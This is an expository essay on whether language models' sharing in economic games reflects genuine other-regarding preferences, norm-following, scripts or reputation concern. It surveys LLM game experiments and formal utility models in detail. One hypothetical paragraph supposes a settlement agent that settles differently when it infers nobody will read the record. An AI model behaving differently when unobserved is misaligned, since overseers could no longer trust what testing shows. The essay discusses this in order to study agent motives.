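# Telling Other-Regarding Preferences Apart from Norm-Following in Language Model Agents

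## The question: why does a language model share?

A person with other-regarding preferences cares about what other people receive as well as what they receive themselves. Experimental economists study these preferences with economic games, in which one player's choice changes how much money another player earns. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models now work as agents that send messages, make purchases and negotiate on someone's behalf. In the games, the models often share money they could keep, and researchers disagree about why.

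Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a typical example in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, that it had $100 and asked how much it would transfer to an anonymous recipient who could do nothing in return. The model gave 46.4% on average, with each possible answer weighted by the probability the model assigned to it. People in the same position give a little under 30%. The model's giving rose to 49.1% when the prompt began by describing it as a "generous" decision maker, and fell to 22.1% when the word was "selfish".

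At least six explanations could account for a gift of nearly half:

- Inequity aversion is a willingness to pay to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's.
- Efficiency concern is a willingness to pay to raise the total payoff of everyone involved, whoever receives it.
- Reciprocity means rewarding kind acts and punishing unkind ones, beyond what the resulting payoffs alone would justify.
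- Reputation concern means acting well because an observer may judge the choice or respond to it later.
- Norm compliance means choosing an action because people regard it as appropriate in the situation, apart from its effect on anyone's payoff.
- A script is the recorded or customary answer to a familiar situation, which a model reproduces even when the payoffs no longer support it.

Inequity aversion, efficiency concern and simple altruism (a weight on the recipient's payoff alone) are other-regarding preferences if they are stable, meaning that the weight on other people's outcomes persists when the wording, the audience and the applicable rule change. The remaining explanations can produce the same gift without any such weight.

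Some of the six candidates explain Llama's gift poorly. The two payoffs add up to $100 however the model divides the money, so efficiency gives it no reason to share. The recipient has done nothing kind or unkind for the model to reciprocate. Several candidates remain, and research on people has not settled between them either. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as common explanations for the same gift. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the norm-based explanation in more detail. On that account, an equal split is the social norm, and giving less causes discomfort that grows with the size of the shortfall and with the giver's general propensity to follow rules. Someone motivated this way could give half without caring how the recipient fares.

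### The four games

Llama was playing the dictator game, the simplest of four games that supply most of the evidence. The dictator has an endowment of *e* units, gives *g* of them to a recipient, and keeps *e* − *g*. The recipient makes no decisions. A purely selfish player, one who cares only about their own payoff, gives nothing. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a third of people give nothing, a third give something but less than half, and a third give half or more.

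The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers *g* out of *e*, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps *e* − *g* and the responder gets *g*; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder takes any positive offer, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer the smallest positive amount. Human proposers offer about 40% on average, and responders almost always reject offers below 10%. A proposer who expects low offers to be rejected may offer 40% out of pure self-interest, so generous offers are hard to interpret.

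In the trust game, a trustor sends some of an endowment to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing. A selfish trustor foresees this and sends nothing, so both forgo the gain from the multiplier. In an experiment described by EconPort, an economics teaching site, each player started with $10, and 30 of 32 trustors sent something. The average transfer across all 32 was $5.16. A trustor may send money out of altruism, to increase the two players' combined payoff, or as a selfish bet on getting more back. The trustee's choice is closer to a dictator's, but the trustee may also send money back to reciprocate the trustor's kindness.

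The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players has *e* units and contributes some amount *c* to a common pool. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, write player *i*'s payoff as

*e* − *c*ᵢ + α(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ), with 1/*n* < α < 1.

Here α is the amount each player receives for every unit in the pool. Suppose four players have 20 units each and α is 0.5. Each contributed unit returns two units to the group but only half a unit to its contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 40 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

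Thielmann and colleagues warn that a single game rarely isolates a single motive, and they recommend comparing different games or variants of one game. They also treat any departure from the selfish prediction as either irrational play or a sign of other-regarding preferences, which seems too narrow even for people. Capraro and colleagues review evidence that people also have moral preferences, meaning they prefer to do what they see as right, and argue that no utility function based only on monetary payoffs can capture these preferences. When a language model shares, there are even more possible explanations because of how developers build these models.

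### How training and prompts could produce sharing

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of human text. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that this text includes ordinary people's reasoning about bargaining and shopping, and most or all published social science. A model may therefore have read many times about the dictator game and how people usually play it before a researcher asks it to play. Horton and colleagues, who favour using models to simulate people, acknowledge that a model may simply repeat results it has memorised.

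Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found traces of this in the explanations that models gave for their choices. In their version of the dictator game, the recipient may refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, offered 40% and explained that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is roughly true of the ultimatum game, but here the dictator gained nothing from acceptance, and a selfish one would have preferred a refusal. The remark is what we would expect if Phi 4 were following a script, though it does not prove that it was, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

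After pretraining, developers train the model further to give answers that people approve of. They often do this by collecting human judgements of which of two answers is better and adjusting the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Cook and colleagues argue that this training can tilt a model towards socially desirable answers even where another choice would earn more in the game. An even split is an easy answer to approve of. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that models may rely on fairness as a safe answer. They add that a model may have no self-interest for generosity to overcome. A model can't spend the money it is given in a game, so giving that money away is poor evidence of concern for the recipient.

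The last influence is the system prompt, which applies only when someone uses the model. It is a block of instructions that the company or developer running the model places ahead of the user's message, often out of the user's sight, and it may assign a role, a tone or a set of rules. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models under eight system prompts, ranging from an empty one to the long prompts of commercial chatbots, and asked each model to divide $10 under the same rules each time. Most models centred on an even split whatever the prompt. Short neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." had little effect on most models, but the long prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several markedly more generous, including models from Google and OpenAI.

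### What "genuine" means here

Since the same gift can have many causes, a useful definition of genuine sharing has to refer to what the model would do in other circumstances. Here, sharing counts as genuinely other-regarding if it changes when the consequences for other people change, for instance when a unit given up brings the recipient four units instead of one. It must also stay the same when those consequences are fixed and something else changes, such as the name of the game, the presence of an audience or the rule that seems to apply.

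Neither condition is enough alone. A model that answers "50" to every question about dividing 100 units is stable, but it would give the same answer if the recipient already had a million. If a model responds to every change in phrasing as well as every change in payoffs, it has no stable weight to measure.

Each explanation predicts its own pattern of change and constancy.

| Explanation | Should change the choice | Should leave it unchanged |
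|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | What each party ends up with, including money the recipient already had | New labels for the same payoffs; an audience |
| Efficiency concern | The multiplier on what the model gives | Which of the other players collects the gain |
| Reciprocity | Whether the other player acted kindly or unkindly beforehand | An audience, if the other player's conduct is the same |
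| Reputation concern | Whether anyone can see the choice or respond to it | The recipient's gain, if no observer can learn of the choice |
| Norm compliance | A different rule, or a description that makes another action appropriate | The recipient's gain, if the same action remains appropriate |
| Script | Loss of resemblance to a well-known experiment | New payoffs inside a familiar description |

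The entries assume that a single explanation accounts for the sharing, but several may operate together. Norm compliance is the hardest to separate from the rest because norms often depend on payoffs. Most people would think an even split less appropriate if the recipient were already rich, so a model that gave less to a rich recipient could be averse to inequality or following that norm. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what counts as appropriate while keeping the payoffs fixed.

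Some models fail the stability condition when only a trivial detail changes. Einwiller and colleagues found that a Gemini model gave away much more when the unit of money was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. People also fail it. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which many human dictators stopped giving once they were also allowed to take a dollar from the recipient, although all their earlier options were still open. Stability is therefore a matter of degree, and a fair test should not require models to be more stable than people are.

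This definition does not involve feelings or consciousness. A thermostat's response to temperature meets similar conditions, but people don't conclude from this that it feels cold. Likewise, a model's results on the tests in the table don't show whether it has any form of experience.

### Whether a model can have preferences

Economists have long been able to set aside the question of inner life by using the revealed-preference approach. An agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome. Economists can estimate that function without deciding what produces the choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to twenty language models. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they don't need to ask whether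 the models are conscious or feel pleasure.

The as-if reading also has a mathematical basis. A language model assigns a score, or logit, to each possible next token. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) considers a model that must state its choice in one token, such as the label A or B. The probability of option *i* is then exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all the options, where *z* is the logit. This is the conditional logit model that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced to describe noisy human choice, with the logit in place of utility.

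The equivalence holds for any set of logits, including logits that are high only because an option comes first on the list. Wang and colleagues found large biases of this kind in several models and had to remove them statistically. Calling the logits "utilities" therefore does not show that they depend on anyone's payoff.

The opposing view is that models do not want anything, and that talk of their preferences is a figure of speech. Cook and colleagues take this view, on the ground that models are not sentient. They still estimate the models' preferences, but claim only to describe how the models respond to incentives, norms and context. Philosophers tend to ask for more than a pattern of choices before attributing preferences. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person produced such text, we would assume they wanted to give a cooperative response,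 and asks whether a model's outputs are also actions motivated by beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, address the same question by examining both the model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

The as-if reading is enough to begin with when asking why models share, because the conditions for genuine sharing concern only choices. The sceptics' view still matters, because if nothing like a desire links a model's choices in one setting to its conduct in another, a preference measured in a game may not carry over. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a failure of this sort in seven models. The models chose very consistently between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, but they wrote no better when good writing would bring about the outcome they preferred.

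Which explanation is right matters in practice because developers can test an agent in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Suppose a company uses an agent to settle payments with small suppliers, and the agent has always split the money evenly in dictator games. If the cause is inequity aversion, the agent should also avoid lopsided settlements that it could impose. If the cause is a script, the agent may stop splitting fairly in an invoice dispute that looks nothing like a laboratory game. An agent driven by reputation may settle differently when it infers that nobody will read the record. A norm-following agent will probably do whatever its instructions present as standard practice, including keeping every disputed dollar. For the same reason, it is the easiest of these agents for the company to correct.

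## The rival motives written as utility functions

Economists write each of these explanations as a utility function, so that a disagreement about motives becomes a disagreement about which quantities the function contains. In the formulas below, *s* is the agent's own payoff and *o* is the other player's. A selfish agent has *U* = *s*. The smallest departure from selfishness is simple altruism,

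*U* = *s* + *wo*,

where *w* is the value the agent places on each unit that the other player receives. An agent with *w* = 0.4 will give up one unit if the other player gains more than 2.5. Capraro and colleagues trace this function to the economist John Ledyard. It handles the ordinary dictator game badly. Each unit given away costs the agent 1 and is worth *w*, so the agent gives nothing if *w* is below 1 and everything if *w* is above 1. No value of *w* makes an even split better than every other division.

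Real choices are noisy, so researchers add a rule for errors, usually the conditional logit introduced earlier, with *U*/τ in place of the logit. The agent nearly always takes the highest-utility option when the noise τ is small, and chooses almost at random when τ is very large. A utility function together with such a rule is a structural model.

### Models that depend only on payoffs

The best-known formula for inequity aversion comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two players it is

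*U* = *s* − α·max(*o* − *s*, 0) − β·max(*s* − *o*, 0).

Here α is the utility an agent loses for each unit it is behind, and β is the utility it loses for each unit it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. An agent with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which they find implausible. They put no upper limit on α. An agent with α = 4 will give up a dollar if this costs a richer opponent at least $1.25.

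In the dictator game, giving away one unit lowers the dictator's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so utility changes by 2β − 1. A dictator with β above 0.5 therefore gives half, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. Many people give an amount in between, and Fehr and Schmidt accept that some dictators' aversion to being ahead is probably not linear. In the ultimatum game, a responder offered a share *x* of the pie gets utility *x* − α(1 − 2*x*) by accepting and 0 by refusing. The responder therefore refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20% for α = 1/3 and 30% for α = 0.75.

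Under this model, unlike the others, an agent who is behind will pay to make the other player poorer, even if that player has done nothing wrong.

With *n* players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties over the *n* − 1 comparisons. Fehr and Schmidt use this version to show that inequity aversion can have no visible effect. Suppose several proposers make offers to one responder, who can take only the highest. At least two of them will offer the whole sum, however much they dislike inequality, because no proposer can bring about an equal outcome alone and each would rather win than lose. Selfish-looking behaviour in a competitive setting is therefore weak evidence of selfish preferences.

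Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, proposed a rival account in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. Their utility has the form *U* = *v*(*s*, *h*), where *s* is the agent's own payoff and *h* is its share of everyone's combined payoff. Utility rises with *s* when *h* is fixed, and for a given *s* it is highest when the agent receives exactly the average. A three-player example shows how this differs from Fehr and Schmidt's model. Suppose the agent has 10 units, and the other two have either 10 each or 0 and 20. The agent's share is one third in both cases, so Bolton and Ockenfels's agent is indifferent. Fehr and Schmidt's agent loses 5(α + β) in utility when the others have 0 and 20, because it is ahead of one and behind the other.

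Neither model has any place for efficiency. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, add it by letting the weight on the other player's payoff depend only on who is ahead:

- When the agent is ahead, *U* = (1 − ρ)*s* + ρ*o*.
- When the agent is behind, *U* = (1 − σ)*s* + σ*o*.

Fehr and Schmidt's two-player function is a special case. When the agent is ahead, *s* − β(*s* − *o*) equals (1 − β)*s* + β*o*, so ρ = β. When it is behind, *s* − α(*o* − *s*) equals (1 + α)*s* − α*o*, so σ = −α. The motives then become ranges of the same two numbers:

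| Motive | Range | Attitude to the other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0 | Never wants it higher |
| Inequity aversion | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | Wants it higher when ahead, lower when behind |
| Social welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | Always wants it higher, especially when ahead |

The sign of σ separates inequity aversion from social-welfare preferences. An agent with σ = 0.2 will give up one unit to help someone who is already richer, provided that person gains more than four. Under inequity aversion σ is negative, so the agent would not make that sacrifice however much the other person gained. When ρ and σ are both one half, the agent is concerned purely with efficiency and maximises the total payoff.

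Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, approach generosity as a consumer's decision about how much to buy at a given price. If each unit given up brings the recipient two, the price of giving is one half. They describe many of their subjects with a function that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

*U* = [*as*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*o*ʳ]^(1/*r*).

The weight on the agent's own payoff is *a*, and *r* measures how willing the agent is to trade one person's payoff for the other's. At *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the agent cares only about the total, so it gives everything away when the price of giving is below 1 and keeps everything when the price is above 1. As *r* falls towards minus infinity, the agent comes to care only about the smaller payoff, so it equalises the two payoffs at any price.

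This function makes a distinctive prediction about how giving responds to its price. If *r* is positive, an agent spends more on the recipient when giving becomes cheaper. If *r* is negative, it spends less, because a smaller gift now brings the recipient close to its own level. Andreoni and Miller's estimates for two groups of subjects show both patterns. With *a* = 0.576 and *r* = 0.669, the best gift rises from 28% of the endowment to 78% when each unit given becomes worth three to the recipient. With *a* = 0.654 and *r* = −0.35, the same change lowers the gift from 38% to 32%. The second agent gives more in the ordinary dictator game, so results from that game alone would make it look more generous.

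In James Andreoni's theory of warm-glow giving, an agent's utility depends on the size of its own gift as well as on what the gift achieves. Suppose a government takes a dollar from a donor and gives it to the cause the donor supports. A donor who cares only about the result can restore the outcome they had chosen by cutting their gift by a dollar, while a donor who also enjoys giving will cut it by less. Warm glow therefore needs its own term in the utility function, separate from any weight on the recipient's payoff, even though both can lead to giving.

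Alexander Cappelen and colleagues instead changed the standard of fairness. Their function is *U* = γ*s* − (β/2)(*s* − *p*)², where *p* is the payoff the agent regards as its fair share, and γ and β are weights on money and fairness. When the players have earned the money, *p* may be an equal share, a share proportional to what each produced, or an intermediate share that rewards effort but not talent. All three standards imply an even split when the money is a windfall, as it is in most laboratory games.

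### Reciprocity and the need for beliefs

None of the functions so far depends on what the other player did beforehand, so reciprocity requires a term for that conduct. *Why social preferences matter* stresses that reciprocity also cannot be motivated by hope of future reward. Someone who returns a favour to get another one is pursuing long-term self-interest.

Charness and Rabin add the term crudely, by reducing both ρ and σ by an amount θ if the other player has misbehaved. An agent with ρ = 0.4 and θ = 0.5 normally helps a poorer player, but would pay to harm the same player after that player acts unfairly. The formula doesn't define misbehaving, and Charness and Rabin needed a longer model to do so.

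Matthew Rabin had offered a definition in 1993, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended the idea in 2004 to games in which players move in turn. Their version is the simpler to write down:

*U* = *s* + *Y*·κ·λ.

The agent's kindness to the other player is κ, the kindness the agent believes it has received is λ, and *Y* is the weight on reciprocity. The value of κ is the payoff the agent expects its action to give the other player, minus the midpoint between the most and the least it could have given. λ is calculated the same way, with the roles exchanged. Because κ and λ are multiplied, returning kindness for kindness or harm for harm raises utility, and reciprocity has no effect when λ is zero.

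Beliefs enter the utility function because a payoff alone doesn't show how kind an action was. Suppose a trustor can keep 5 units or send them, in which case the trustee receives 15. If the trustor sends them and expects nothing back, it intends the trustee to end up with 15 instead of 0. The midpoint of those two payoffs is 7.5, and 15 exceeds it by 7.5, so λ is 7.5. If the trustor expects to get 10 back, it intends the trustee to end up with only 5, and λ is 2.5. The trustee receives the same 15 units in both cases, so how kind the transfer seems depends on the trustee's belief about what the trustor believed it would get back.

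In standard game theory, utility depends only on how the game ends. Here it also depends on the players' beliefs, so two endings with identical payoffs can have different utilities. Economists model such cases with psychological game theory. Its predictions are harder to derive because beliefs and actions have to be consistent with each other. One game can also have several consistent outcomes. In Rabin's model, two players in a prisoner's dilemma with small stakes may both cooperate because each expects kindness, or both defect because each expects harm. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out of their model, partly to avoid these difficulties.

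Unlike Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, Rabin divides each kindness term by the range of payoffs available, so it has no units and always lies between −1 and ½. His utility function is *U* = *s* + λ(1 + κ). As the stakes rise, self-interest eventually outweighs kindness, because the monetary payoff can keep growing while the kindness terms stay within those bounds.

Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher (2006) changed the measure of kindness. They compare what the other player's action leaves the agent with what it leaves that player, so an action is kind if it puts the agent ahead. They multiply this difference by an intention factor, which is 1 when the other player clearly chose the result and can fall to a minimum ε when that player had no real choice. The agent's utility is its own payoff plus the product of a weight, this measure of kindness, and the change that the agent's response makes to the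 other player's payoff. If ε is above zero, the agent still responds somewhat to an unequal outcome that nobody intended. The model therefore combines reciprocity and inequity aversion. Charness and Rabin point out that, in this model, people resent a refusal to end up behind less than a refusal to share equally.

All three models predict that an offer of 2 units out of 10 is more acceptable if the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing than if the proposer could have offered 5. Payoff-only models cannot predict this difference.

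David Levine's 1998 model reaches similar behaviour without intentions. Levine noticed that if simple spite explained why responders reject low offers, there would have to be so much of it that proposers should offer considerably more than they do. He proposed instead that people are more altruistic towards altruists:

*U* = *s* + [(*t*ᵢ + λ*t*ⱼ)/(1 + λ)]·*o*.

In this formula *t*ᵢ is the agent's own altruism, *t*ⱼ is the other player's, and λ, now a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the other player's character matters. The agent treats an act as evidence about the person who did it, rather than as something to repay. The two models therefore make different predictions when the agent learns that a stranger has been generous to somebody else. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula gives the agent no reason to respond, because the stranger has shown it no kindness, but Levine's raises the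 weight on the stranger's payoff.

### Reputation

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2006) also make beliefs part of utility, but the beliefs are an observer's beliefs about the agent. Capraro and colleagues give the function as a direct benefit plus a reputational benefit. If *a* is how much the agent does for others, the direct benefit is

*D*(*a*) = (*v*ₐ + *v*ᵧ*y*)*a* − *c*(*a*),

where *v*ₐ is how much the agent values the good deed, *v*ᵧ is how much it values money, *y* is any payment for each unit of the deed, and *c*(*a*) is the cost. The reputational benefit is

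*R*(*a*) = *x*[γₐE(*v*ₐ | *a*, *y*) − γᵧE(*v*ᵧ | *a*, *y*)].

The two expectations are observers' estimates of the agent's generosity and greed after they see its action and earnings. The weight γₐ measures how much the agent wants to look generous, γᵧ measures how much it wants to avoid looking greedy, and *x* is the probability that anyone sees the action.

If nobody can see the choice, *x* is zero and the reputational term vanishes. As the payment *y* rises, observers have more reason to attribute the deed to greed, so an agent that cares about its image may do less when offered money. An agent that cares only about the beneficiary and its own money has no such reason to do less.

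Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) used reputation to explain why so many dictators give exactly half and so few give 45%. With the endowment set to 1, their function is

*U* = *f*(*s*, *m*) + *t*·*g*(*s* − ½).

Here *m* is the dictator's social image, *t* is how much the dictator cares about equality, and *g* is highest at an even split. The audience cannot see *t* and must infer it from the gift. A dictator who does not care much about equality may give half so that the audience thinks they care a lot. A gift of 45% costs almost as much but does not create that impression, so gifts bunch at exactly one half.

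They derived a second prediction from the same function. If a chance device sometimes overrides the dictator and gives the recipient a fixed, very small amount, dictators who want to keep the money should choose that same amount, because the audience will not know whether to blame them or the device. A dislike of inequality alone would not explain this choice.

### Norms

Norm models add a term for the action itself. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) write

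*U*(*a*) = *V*(*s*) + γ*N*(*a*).

*V* is the value of the agent's own money. *N*(*a*) is the appropriateness rating of action *a*, which is negative if people consider the action inappropriate. The society's ratings are the same for everyone in it, while γ is how much the individual cares about doing what is appropriate. The recipient's payoff does not appear in the function, so it can affect the choice only through *N*.

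This formula can explain the dictators mentioned earlier who stop giving once they are allowed to take a dollar. Adding an option does not change the payoffs of the old options, so a utility function based only on payoffs must rank giving and keeping the same way before and after the change. But people rate keeping everything as much less inappropriate when taking was also possible, so *N* for keeping rises and keeping can become the best choice.

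Krupka and Weber's *N* measures what people think others would approve of, which is not always what the agent thinks is right. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan choosing between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. The vegan may know that most people would find buying the steak acceptable, but buys the vegan meal anyway. Capraro and Perc (2021) replace *N*(*a*) with a personal rating *P*ᵢ(*a*) for such cases, and other economists include both ratings with separate weights. If a language model is maximizing *N*, its choices should follow its report of what people approve of, whereas if it is maximizing *P*ᵢ, they should follow its report of what is right.

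Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov (2016) put the emphasis on the individual's weight. In their model, a norm sets an ideal contribution *x*\*, and an agent who contributes a smaller amount *x* has utility

*U* = *s* − φ·*g*(*x*\* − *x*),

where *g* grows with the shortfall and φ is the agent's propensity to follow rules. There is no penalty for contributing *x*\* or more. They measure φ in a task that affects nobody else, where obeying an arbitrary rule costs the participant money. The resulting prediction is unusual: people who obey a pointless rule should also give more in a dictator game. Nothing in a payoff-only model connects the two.

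In later work they calculate the norm from the payoffs. The most appropriate outcome is the one with the least total dissatisfaction, meaning the sum of the gaps between what players got and what they could have got. This removes the need to collect ratings. But because appropriateness then depends only on payoffs, rewording the options cannot change it, and an outcome that is better for everyone always counts as more appropriate. The model therefore cannot explain why someone would tell the truth when a lie would benefit both parties.

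### What if everyone acted this way?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) formalise a moral principle associated with Immanuel Kant, that one should act as one would want everyone to act. They call an agent that partly follows this principle *homo moralis*. Its utility is

*U*(*a*, *b*) = (1 − *k*)·π(*a*, *b*) + *k*·π(*a*, *a*),

where *a* is the agent's action, *b* is the other player's, π is the agent's payoff, and *k*, from 0 to 1, is its degree of morality. The agent evaluates its action twice, once against what the other player will actually do and once as though the other player would do the same. At *k* = 0 it is selfish.

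Suppose two people can each pay 4 units towards a project that returns 10 to each of them, but only if both pay. The agent is certain that the other person will not pay. Paying would cost the agent 4 and help nobody, so an agent motivated by altruism, inequity aversion or efficiency would not pay. A Kantian agent gives weight *k* to the 6 it would gain if both paid, so it values paying at −4(1 − *k*) + 6*k*, which is positive when *k* is above 0.4. An agent that pays is therefore not weighing its effects on anyone, although it might be following an ordinary norm rather than Kantian reasoning.

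The formula needs an adjustment for games with unequal roles. The standard solution is to assume that the agent is equally likely to have either role and to evaluate a plan for both. In an ordinary dictator game, *homo moralis* then keeps the money, because universal giving would not raise the average payoff. The total is fixed, so each person would average half the endowment over the two roles whether everyone gave half or everyone gave nothing.

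In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) describe similar contrasts in other games. In the ultimatum game, a Kantian agent makes an unequal offer as proposer and accepts any offer as responder. In the trust game, it keeps the money when the return from cooperation is low. For instance, the trustee might choose between 45 for each player and 90 for itself with 10 for the trustor. A trustee who cared only about the trustor would choose 45 each. But if everyone took the 90, each person would average 50 over the two roles, which is more than 45, so a Kantian trustee takes the 90.

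Lu and colleagues combine both kinds of concern in a single function, with a Kantian weight κ, which plays the same role as *k* above, and Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. The function uses the agent's beliefs about the other player to calculate the expected payoff and the expected gaps, but the Kantian term replaces those beliefs with the agent's own strategy. They fit the function to GPT-4o's choices and treat the estimates as a compact description of its behaviour, without claiming to have recovered its internal preferences.

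### Can wording itself have utility?

Capraro and colleagues argue that utility should depend on how options are described as well as on their outcomes. A utility function based only on monetary payoffs must rank two options the same way however they are labelled, but people's rankings change with the labels. Responders in the ultimatum game refuse low offers more often when the button reads "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it reads "reducing the proposer's payoff". In a choice between an equal division and a larger but unequal total, people lean towards the equal division when the options are labelled "more fair" and "less fair", and towards the larger total when it is labelled "more generous".

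Adam Bjorndahl, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass formalized this idea in 2013 as the language-based game. The language is a set of statements about the game, and a situation is a complete and consistent description in that language. Players assign utilities to situations. The statements can cover actions, beliefs or anything else the players care about. If they cover only actions, the result is ordinary game theory.

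One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between players who hate to live up to low expectations. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who defects when the other expected it also loses 6 units of utility, so defecting is then worth at most −1, while cooperating is worth at least 0. A player who knows that the other expects defection will therefore cooperate out of indignation, without any concern for the other's payoff.

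The language may also distinguish fewer outcomes than actually exist. If an agent's utility depends only on whether a gift is described as "selfish", "fair" or "generous", then gifts of 48% and 50% may have the same utility because both count as fair. Utility jumps where the description changes. Capraro and colleagues explain prices ending in .99 in the same way.

To use the theory, someone has to put numbers on the words. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried sentiment scores. They gave GPT-4 the instructions from 61 conditions of published dictator games and asked how positive or negative people would find each action on a scale from 1 to 7. Keeping everything averaged 2.60, giving half 5.23 and giving everything 5.37. For each condition they calculated

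Δ*S* = *S*(half) − *S*(zero),

except that when giving everything scored higher than giving half, they replaced *S*(half) with the average of those two scores. Across the studies, a higher Δ*S* went with more sharing. The pooled coefficient was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.13.

The result supports the claim that descriptions help predict choices, but it does not establish that words have a value of their own. GPT-4's scores may largely reflect how appropriate people consider each action, in which case Krupka and Weber's *N* could predict the choices as well. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the studies. To separate the two theories, an experimenter would need new labels that change an action's sentiment but not its appropriateness rating.

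Capraro and colleagues show that language-based utility can accommodate every regularity in their review, including those that payoff-only models cannot explain. But a function that may assign any number to any sentence can fit any result after the fact, so researchers must fix the scores in advance for it to make predictions that could prove wrong.

### One choice under every model

An agent has 12 units and can keep them all, give 3, or give 6. The recipient starts with nothing, and the experimenter triples every unit given. The payoffs, with the agent's first, are (12, 0), (9, 9) and (6, 18). The table gives each option's utility for plausible parameter values. These utilities can be compared only within a row.

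| Motive | Assumed values | Keep all | Give 3 | Give 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | None | 12 | 9 | 6 | Keep all |
| Simple altruism | *w* = 0.4 | 12 | 12.6 | 13.2 | Give 6 |
| Inequity aversion | α = 0.5, β = 0.4 | 7.2 | 9 | 0 | Give 3 |
| Relative share | *U* = *s* − 16(*h* − ½)² | 8 | 9 | 5 | Give 3 |
| Social welfare | ρ = 0.4, σ = 0.3 | 7.2 | 9 | 9.6 | Give 6 |
| CES, positive *r* | *a* = 0.576, *r* = 0.669 | 5.3 | 9 | 10.6 | Give 6 |
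| CES, negative *r* | *a* = 0.654, *r* = −0.35 | 0 | 9 | 8.4 | Give 3 |
| Reciprocity to intentions | *Y* = 0.2, λ = 0 | 12 | 9 | 6 | Keep all |
| Reciprocity to character | *t*ᵢ = *t*ⱼ = 0.4, λ = 0.5 | 12 | 12.6 | 13.2 | Give 6 |
| Reputation | Observers reward either gift with an image worth 4 | 12 | 13 | 10 | Give 3 |
| Reputation and equality | As above, less 8(*h* − ½)² | 10 | 13 | 9.5 | Give 3 |
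| Appropriateness | γ = 4; *N* = −0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 8.8 | 12.6 | 8.4 | Give 3 |
| Rule-following | φ = 1.5; the norm is to give 3 | 7.5 | 9 | 6 | Give 3 |
| Kantian morality | *k* = 0.5; others give nothing | 6 | 6.75 | 7.5 | Give 6 |
| Wording | 1.5 × sentiment scores of 2, 5, 5 | 15 | 16.5 | 13.5 | Give 3 |

The row for intentions uses Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula. Rabin's formula and Falk and Fischbacher's with ε at zero give the same choice, because the recipient has not yet acted. Andreoni and Bernheim's formula covers only a fixed sum, so the row for reputation and equality extends it by measuring equality as the agent's share of the total.

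Eight of the fifteen rows lead to a gift of 3, so an observer can infer very little from that gift. The predictions diverge when the experimenter changes one feature of the situation. If the recipient has already been kind to the agent and λ = 4, the utilities for intention-based reciprocity become 4.8, 9 and 13.2, and the agent gives 6. If the recipient is spiteful, with *t*ⱼ = −0.2, the agent who responds to character keeps everything. So does Charness and Rabin's agent if the recipient has misbehaved and θ is 0.3. When nobody can see the choice, the agents in both reputation rows also switch to keeping everything.

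Removing the multiplier makes the Kantian agent keep all 12 units, since universal giving no longer creates any extra units. A new custom that people should keep what the experimenter assigns them would reverse the ratings in the appropriateness row. A norm-follower with γ = 4 would then keep everything, even though the recipient could still gain 18 units. Replacing the descriptions with the letters A, B and C gives every option the same sentiment score, so the agent in the wording row keeps the money.

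## What choices alone can and cannot identify

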